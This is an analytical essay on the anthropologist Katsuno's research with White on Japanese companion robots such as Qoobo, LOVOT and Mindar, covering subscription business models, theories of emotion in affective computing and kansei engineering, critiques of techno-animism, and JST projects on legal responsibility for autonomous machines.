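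The sample is also small and unusual. The participants came to a workshop at Katsuno's own university, and some may have wanted to give a professor interesting answers. Both women had hoped for a pet before they took Qoobo home, and Katsuno and White chose their accounts as typical in theme but "particularly evocative". The participants also influenced one another. Kaori said she noticed that Qoobo wasn't warm only when Hikari pointed it out. The study is good evidence that touch can comfort someone who knows she is holding a machine. It doesn't show how many people would feel this, or whether older people or men would respond the same way.

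Other fieldwork in Japan emphasizes company more than touch. Tech Briefs' *People Not Design Features Make a Robot Social* reports on research by Kamino, who visited homes, robot shops, cafés and conventions. One couple had chosen a robot over a living pet because it carried less "emotional risk", and had planned for its care after their own deaths. Kamino found that manufacturers and owners had created norms for treating robots as social, partly through sponsored events and regular public meetings. AIBO's owners also met to swap stories and watch their robots play. The two students who had Qoobo in an apartment for a week missed most of these social activities, so they may have grown less attached to it than they would have in a club.

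Katsuno and White describe robots like Qoobo as a "companion species". They take the phrase from the theorist Donna Haraway, who uses it for beings that shape each other over time, though not on equal terms, as people and dogs have. Katsuno had already applied it to humanoid robots in a talk in Toronto in 2012. In January 2023, Katsuno and White presented the idea to engineers in *Social Robot as Companion Species*, a four-page review in the Journal of the Robotics Society of Japan. That November they published "The Japanese Pursuit of Human–Robot Companionship", a six-page article in Current History, a journal of world affairs. Neither article had room for much new fieldwork. They mainly bring the subject to roboticists and to readers interested in international affairs, few of whom would read a book on consumer culture theory.

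### How attachment becomes income

People get bored with companion robots, which is a commercial weakness. Executives in the industry talk about a "three-month barrier", after which owners lose interest. Bandai had a similar problem with Tamagotchi, the egg-shaped virtual pet it launched in 1996. The company eventually sold 40 million of the first series, but it noticed too late that the craze had ended, and the unsold stock led to the largest loss in its history.

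Katsuno and White argue that touch helps companies get past the barrier and that cloud computing lets them charge for it. Toy makers used to revive a product by releasing a new version. A robot connected to the company's servers can use data from its interactions with its owner to adapt to them week by week, and the owner pays a monthly fee for data management and maintenance. In their view, the company is updating the owner's relationship with the robot. They call this way of making goods profitable by making them seem alive "capitalist-animism", a term they borrow from Steven Shaviro and other writers. Shaviro adds that consumers who see products as animate aren't deluded, because capitalism really does work that way.

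White's post for CASTAC gives a price of 299,800 yen (about 2,700 dollars at the time) for a single LOVOT, plus a monthly fee of 8,980 to 19,980 yen. The fees would exceed the purchase price in just under three years on the cheapest plan and in the sixteenth month on the most expensive. White and a co-author reported in Anthropology News that Gatebox, which sells a holographic companion in a glass capsule, asked for a monthly "cohabitation fee" of only 1,500 yen.

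Katsuno and White's evidence about feelings comes from different robots than their evidence about money, which weakens their argument. They mention no monthly fee for Qoobo and give no figures on whether owners of haptic creatures stay interested longer than owners of other robots. Both students' excitement faded within about a week, although Kaori kept using hers. Katsuno and White credit the toy market, rather than laboratories, with discovering how much touch matters, but a researcher at a national institute had been working on the robot seal Paro since 1993, three years before Tamagotchi.

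The students' complaints support the commercial argument in one way. They wanted Qoobo to be warm and to come to them, and LOVOT has wheels and skin heated to the temperature of a newborn baby. A company can find out what people miss in a cheap robot and sell it to them in an expensive one with a subscription.

Subscriptions also change what it means for a robot to die. The newer aibo and LOVOT store their history online, and a company can load it into a new body. A LOVOT fan whom White calls Aya was thrilled by the idea of a companion that never died, while a former Sony employee told him that the result would be more like a clone. If the companion never dies, its owner never has a natural moment to stop paying. Storing the robot's history online could also make owners more dependent on the company. When Sony abandoned the first AIBO, Norimatsu could keep the robots going with a screwdriver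 and spare parts. He would have a much harder time if their personalities were on a server that Sony had switched off.

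## How does he think culture should enter the design and regulation of emotional machines?

Katsuno wants people who build or regulate emotional machines to ask what theory of emotion each machine contains, and not to settle for "Western" or "Japanese" as the answer. He and White argue this most fully in their 2022 essay on artificial emotional intelligence. The term covers technologies that perform, recognise or record emotional states, such as a robot that acts pleased to see its owner or software that reads the faces of people watching an advert.

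### Why engineers pick the theories they do

A programmer who wants a machine to respond to sadness has to decide what sadness is and which signs of it a sensor can detect. White had earlier argued that engineers pick simple theories. To support this, White and Katsuno quote the computer scientists Ruth Aylett and Ana Paiva, who observe that people in their field favour psychological theories that are already specific or easy to make specific. A theory can therefore succeed in engineering while psychologists still dispute it.

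Ekman's theory of six basic emotions had this advantage because in 1978 he and Wallace Friesen published a system for coding facial expressions as combinations of small movements. The second edition runs to more than 500 pages and gives programmers something close to a ready-made specification. The system became the usual basis for affective computing, the field that Rosalind Picard of MIT named in a 1995 paper. Picard wanted computers to recognise human emotion, express emotion, and in some sense have it.

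Companies from Picard's circle have since sold wristbands that track anxiety through the skin and heart rate, and software that records viewers' expressions. In Europe, border officials tested a system that looked for lies in travellers' tiny facial movements. White and Katsuno object that all these devices record outward signs, which the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett has argued are far from the same as feelings. The devices can also mislead users about how accurate they are.

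A wrong reading does an advertiser little harm, but a traveller wrongly flagged as lying could miss a flight or worse. If people from different places show nerves differently, the software will also misjudge some groups more often than others. White and Katsuno's essay gives a reason to test such systems on many populations before using them, but it doesn't include error rates by country, so it doesn't show how badly the systems would perform.

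### The Japanese alternative, and why it isn't simply Japanese

They draw a comparison with kansei engineering, the Japanese field that fits products to people's senses and feelings. Mitsuo Nagamachi of Hiroshima University began a programme of "emotional engineering" in 1970 and renamed it kansei engineering in 1988. Japanese manufacturers had been designing for a standard human body, but researchers came to think customers wanted products that suited their individual sensibilities. Nagamachi's method translated a customer's feeling about a product into elements of its design. If drivers say they want a car to feel snug, for example, a kansei engineer looks for the seat, sounds and dashboard that produce that feeling.

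Picard designs machines to identify what a person feels, while kansei engineers try to find out what would make the person comfortable. Kansei researchers also tend to locate feeling in the relation between a person and their surroundings. One of them, Yoshio Shimizu, wrote that culture nurtures a person's kansei. In 2005 a committee of the Science Council of Japan defined kansei as the ability to form relationships and called it the basic human capacity to shape society.

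White and Katsuno contrast universal emotions in the West with relationships in the East in order to challenge that division. The word *kansei* was originally a translation of the English "sensibility" and the German *Sinnlichkeit*, a term from Kant's philosophy. Kansei researchers also measured bodies, much as Picard's colleagues did. After Japan launched a national project on sensory measurement in 1991, they built devices that gauged stress from skin temperature and hormones in saliva. Japanese engineers also took up Ekman's ideas early. Hiroshi Kobayashi and colleagues published work on a robot face with six basic emotions in 1994, a year before Picard's paper.

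The contrast persists partly because it is useful. Some kansei researchers told White and Katsuno that Japanese work has heart while Western work has reason, and that the world needs such sensitivity in an environmental crisis. Other Japanese academics were disappointed that colleagues left *kansei* untranslated in English, which they thought made Japan look exotic. Šabanović (2014), in *Inventing Japan's 'robotics culture'*, had already used kansei robotics as one of three examples of scientists invoking culture to justify their work and help the public accept it.

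### Taking LOVOT apart

LOVOT, the furry robot on wheels from Groove X, is the essay's main example. It can store up to 1,000 faces through a camera in the horn on its head. It can also record facial expressions as signs of different emotions, although company staff told White and Katsuno that they had not yet switched this function on. The robot scores and ranks people by how they treat it, and whoever cuddles it most ranks highest. This is close to affective computing, because the machine detects a sign, classifies it and gives it a number.

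LOVOT's warm body, soft fur and nose that vibrates when pressed don't require the robot to infer what its owner is feeling. White and Katsuno connect these features to kansei engineering's interest in comfort. The Japan Society of Kansei Engineering gave LOVOT the top prize in its "cute" design award in 2019.

It is more useful for a designer to ask what each part of LOVOT assumes than to label the robot Eastern or Western. LOVOT's ranking of people, for instance, treats touch as the measure of affection, so a child who adores the robot but is shy about picking it up would rank near the bottom. That ranking could be wrong in either Japan or the United States.

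White and Katsuno end their essay with the anthropologist Lila Abu-Lughod, who urged her colleagues in 1991 to write "against culture" because the concept tends to separate groups and rank them. They keep the concept but want people to use it in more varied ways. This gives engineers little practical advice. White and Katsuno don't specify whom a company should consult, how many models of emotion a robot needs, or what a robot should do when two people in one household show affection differently, and they don't propose any rules for regulators. They had addressed engineers in a 2019 conference paper on affective computing, whose subtitle included the phrase "principles of application".

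### An android bodhisattva and Buddhist models of emotion

Engineers can also bring in people from a tradition at the start. In March 2019 Kōdaiji, a Zen temple in Kyoto, unveiled Mindar, an android it presents as a manifestation of Kannon, the bodhisattva of compassion. (A bodhisattva is a being who helps others towards enlightenment.) Baffelli (2021), in *The Android and the Fax*, describes how Mindar moves, speaks, records what it sees and gives sermons on the Heart Sutra, a short Buddhist scripture. The temple partnered with Hiroshi Ishiguro, the Osaka University roboticist whose female android Robertson criticised.

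White and Katsuno (2023), in *Modelling emotion, perfecting heart*, call Mindar a "technology of affect" because the engineers and monks who developed it wanted it to affect visitors' feelings. Using a method called "disassembling", they take such machines apart conceptually and examine them in performance. They argue that the machines also weaken people's learned associations between artificial beings and particular feelings. For example, a visitor who knows androids from films might expect menace but hear a sermon on compassion.

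White and Katsuno see this as a way for AI to change society through feeling. That is plausible, but hearing one sermon on a day out may change only how people feel about Mindar. A good test would be to ask visitors again six months later, preferably about a different robot.

Katsuno and White have since turned to Buddhism for theories of emotion. Doshisha University lists their 2025 chapter for MIT Press as "Mindful Machines: Buddhist Models of Emotion for Human-Robot Flourishing". In the contents of the book, which Johnson edited, the title begins "Western and Buddhist Psychological Models of Emotion". The 2022 essay did not offer engineers an alternative to Ekman, and Buddhist psychology would give them one. But engineers would still have to make it specific enough to program, and in doing so they might lose what made it different. Pairing "Western" with "Buddhist" also brings back some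 of the contrast that the essay tried to get past.

### Two chapters on what AI means in Japan

Katsuno contributed to two chapters of *Imagining AI*, a 2023 Oxford University Press collection about how different countries picture intelligent machines. He and White wrote the section on Japanese in one of them, "The Meanings of AI", a seven-author comparison of the term across cultures. In their 2022 essay, they cite that chapter on the place of the heart in Japanese ideas of intelligence. They add that a visit by Norbert Wiener in 1956 prompted much of the early translation of AI research, so foreign ideas were part of Japanese thinking about AI from the beginning.

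The other chapter, "Engineering Robots with Heart in Japan", is about the politics of cultural difference. Gray's Stanford master's thesis, *Living with Robots, Life with Robots* (2026), summarises it as showing that Japanese robotics has centred on heart more than cognition, and that this is a political practice of making Japan different. An engineer who promises a robot with *kokoro* (heart) is making a claim about Japan as well as describing a design goal.

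### The dispute over techno-animism

Japanese roboticists often make such claims about spirits. Kohei Ogawa, who designed Mindar, told the BBC that Japanese people can see a god in any object. Minoru Asada wrote in 2010 that the Japanese feel that even desks and cups have souls, and so accept fairly easily that a robot could have a heart. Kureha, a philosopher at Yamaguchi University, quotes both men in the 2021 critique of techno-animism. Asada leads the robotics team on two research projects in which Katsuno leads the anthropologists.

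Kureha divides the theory into three claims: that the Japanese have an unusually animist and friendly attitude to artificial things, that they inherited this attitude from a traditional harmony with nature, and that this attitude better prepares them for a society with robots.

Kureha finds some evidence that Japanese people are more animistic, but little that they are friendlier to robots. In surveys, Japanese students were more likely than European or American ones to agree that objects can have souls. But when Bartneck and colleagues compared attitudes to robots in seven countries in 2007, Americans were the most positive. A 2014 study found Japanese and European students about equally positive, although the Japanese liked human-shaped robots more. In a study of Japanese and American university staff, the Japanese were more favourable on a questionnaire, but a test of automatic associations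 found no difference.

Belief in souls doesn't guarantee kindness. Children in one study mistreated a robot even though they saw it as humanlike, and in Japanese folklore old tools that acquire spirits sometimes curse people.

The historical claim is weaker. Kureha cites the historian Conrad Totman, who found that Japan had two severe bouts of deforestation before it industrialised. During the second, the government and villages saved the forests by restricting felling and planting trees, for practical reasons rather than out of love of nature.

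Kureha thinks praise for techno-animism could do harm as Japan prepares for robots. It could distract people from problems such as sexist robot design. Robertson reported that roboticists sometimes cut short her questions about women's work by calling them a Western way of thinking. Encouraging people to treat robots like animals could also help manufacturers exploit their attachment. But Kureha notes that most people who act as if a robot has a mind deny that it does when asked, so they are probably playing along. The argument that techno-animism is factually wrong is stronger than the argument that it does harm.

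In a 2022 symposium talk, Kureha said the critique came out of a research programme led by Ishiguro, and that the work included about three years in a robotics laboratory at Osaka University. This background makes it hard to dismiss Kureha as an outsider who dislikes robots.

Someone who accepts all this can still learn from Japanese thought. McStay (2021), in *Emotional AI, Ethics, and Japanese Spice*, draws lessons for AI ethics from four modern Japanese philosophers, including Nishida Kitaro and Watsuji Tetsurō. McStay thinks their ideas of community, wholeness, sincerity and heart could correct the debate's focus on the individual. All four engaged closely with Western philosophy, and their arguments can be good even if most people in Japan have never read them. A survey showing that the Japanese are no fonder of robots than Americans are would not weaken McStay's case.

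Katsuno and White stand between these positions. Like Kureha, they doubt that the Japanese have a special bond with robots, and they argue that people learn to sense animacy. But they are more interested in what engineers and priests do with ideas about spirit than in whether those ideas are true of Japan. They are therefore better at explaining why a memorial service for robot dogs moves people, but Kureha's surveys are a better guide for a ministry that wants to know whether the public will accept care robots.

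White writes more directly about the possible harm in a 2023 article for Anthropology News, which draws on his fieldwork with Katsuno but which he wrote alone. He quotes Kaname Hayashi, the founder of Groove X, who predicts that the border between living and nonliving things may disappear and that "ultimate diversity leads to peace". White asks whether welcoming robots might come at the expense of other people, such as care workers from Southeast Asia.

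Gray takes up their "affect as method" and argues that earlier critics were too quick to debunk what roboticists say about culture. Gray interviewed an older man in Tokyo who lives with a LOVOT called Sakura. He says that he feels its heart, and also that a computer created that heart. His answer shows what a sympathetic interviewer can learn. But he also suggests that Japanese people may be readier than others to see a robot as family, and Gray treats this as crucial to explaining why such relationships took root in Japan. One owner's opinion isn't enough evidence for that, and Kureha's surveys give reason to doubt it. The thesis shows how easily a method that takes people's feelings seriously can lead back to generalisations about a nation.

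### Who is responsible when a machine influences its user?

Katsuno does most of his applied work in teams led by Tatsuhiko Inatani, a law professor at Kyoto University. From January 2020 to September 2023, the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), a public research funder, funded a project on how to distribute legal responsibility in a "multi-species society", where the species include autonomous machines. JST also helped fund the 2022 essay.

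Inatani's final report starts from accidents. Suppose a car's autopilot gradually makes its driver less attentive, and the car hits someone. The law can blame the driver for failing to resist an influence he didn't notice, or the designer for failing to foresee it. Inatani's team considers both demands impossible to meet, and worries that fear of punishment would deter people from making or using such machines. It favours "agile governance", in which governments, companies and users keep revising the rules as they learn more. Japan's economy ministry cited the team's work in its reports on this approach. In its evaluation of the project, JST (2023) warned that developers might become careless if they assume they can always fix problems later.

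Katsuno led the anthropology group. Its job was to record how people design machines that seem intelligent and how those machines change people, and to compare Japan with Britain. According to Inatani, the group found that people in the two countries understand and accept autonomous machines differently, and traced the contexts behind these differences.

The lawyers' interpretation of the project fits poorly with Katsuno's published views, and it would be a mistake to attribute it to him. Psychologists and engineers on the project surveyed people in both countries about accidents involving self-driving cars. The British respondents traced the accidents to a few clear causes and assigned less blame overall, while the Japanese respondents saw more causes and assigned more blame. Inatani's report interprets this as a possible sign of different worldviews, analytic and individualist in the "West"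 and holistic and relational in the "East". Despite the report's quotation marks, this is the kind of contrast that Katsuno and White argued against in work funded by the same grant. News coverage or experience with insurers might also explain the difference.

### Living with "co-habitant" robots

The second project, JST's *Transdisciplinary Study on the ELSI of Building Intimate Relationship*, runs from October 2023 to March 2027. ELSI stands for ethical, legal and social issues. The project's stated aim is a legal system and a code of ethics for engineers who build robots that form close relationships with people.

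Katsuno is the only listed member of the anthropology group, so its part of Inatani's annual report for fiscal 2024 (稲谷, 2024) is the best guide to his thinking. He is tracing how Japanese designers came to build "weak" or incomplete robots, which need people's help. He draws on Ivan Illich's idea of convivial tools and on the anthropologist Arturo Escobar, who wants design to support many ways of living instead of one modern way. The group suggests that emotional, interdependent life with such robots may offer an alternative to a capitalism built on control and ownership.

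That is hard to reconcile with his earlier work on how companies turn attachment into income. The robot in the study is Panasonic's NICOBO. Its owners sign a service contract, and their interactions with it go to Panasonic's servers. Katsuno and White had warned about companies collecting emotional data. Owners may learn from the robot to enjoy depending on others, while also coming to depend on Panasonic.

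The fieldwork is still at an early stage. Katsuno planned pilot interviews with nine NICOBO owners, followed by long-term interviews with ten participants in the psychologists' experiment. Paperwork with Panasonic caused delays, so he extended the pilot instead. By the report's own account, the pilot reached only people keen to build a relationship with the robot, and nobody who gave up quickly or disliked it. The report includes no findings from the interviews. The psychologists separately surveyed 336 owners, including questions about loneliness and dependence, but that survey also drew on people who had kept their contracts.

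Hearing from the missing owners would help the lawyers write rules for these robots more than hearing from another enthusiast. Someone who put NICOBO in a cupboard after two weeks could explain whether it was boring, expensive or upsetting, and a regulator would need to respond differently to each.

At the Robotics Society of Japan's 2022 conference, Katsuno gave a talk on how robotics and the humanities could work together on "culture". In June 2024, he and Inatani both spoke at a workshop on AI and criminal law held by the Criminal Law Society of Japan, where Katsuno discussed AI and robots as cultural phenomena. Doshisha University lists a 2023 report on the future of work under Katsuno's name. The report is from the Global Partnership on AI, an international body that advises on AI policy. The entry does not specify what he contributed, so the report's conclusions are not evidence of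 his own opinions.

### What he has said about AI risk

Katsuno's stated concerns are about machines that deal with emotion. He and White have warned that these machines may misread people, and that companies may present one theory of emotion as universal and may use people's feelings for robots to collect private data. His work with Inatani also covers accidents and legal liability, but the lawyers make most of those arguments.

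None of the publications and talks that Doshisha listed for Katsuno in July 2025 has a title about catastrophic risk from AI, or about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The titles show that neither has been a main subject of his research, but not what he thinks about them.
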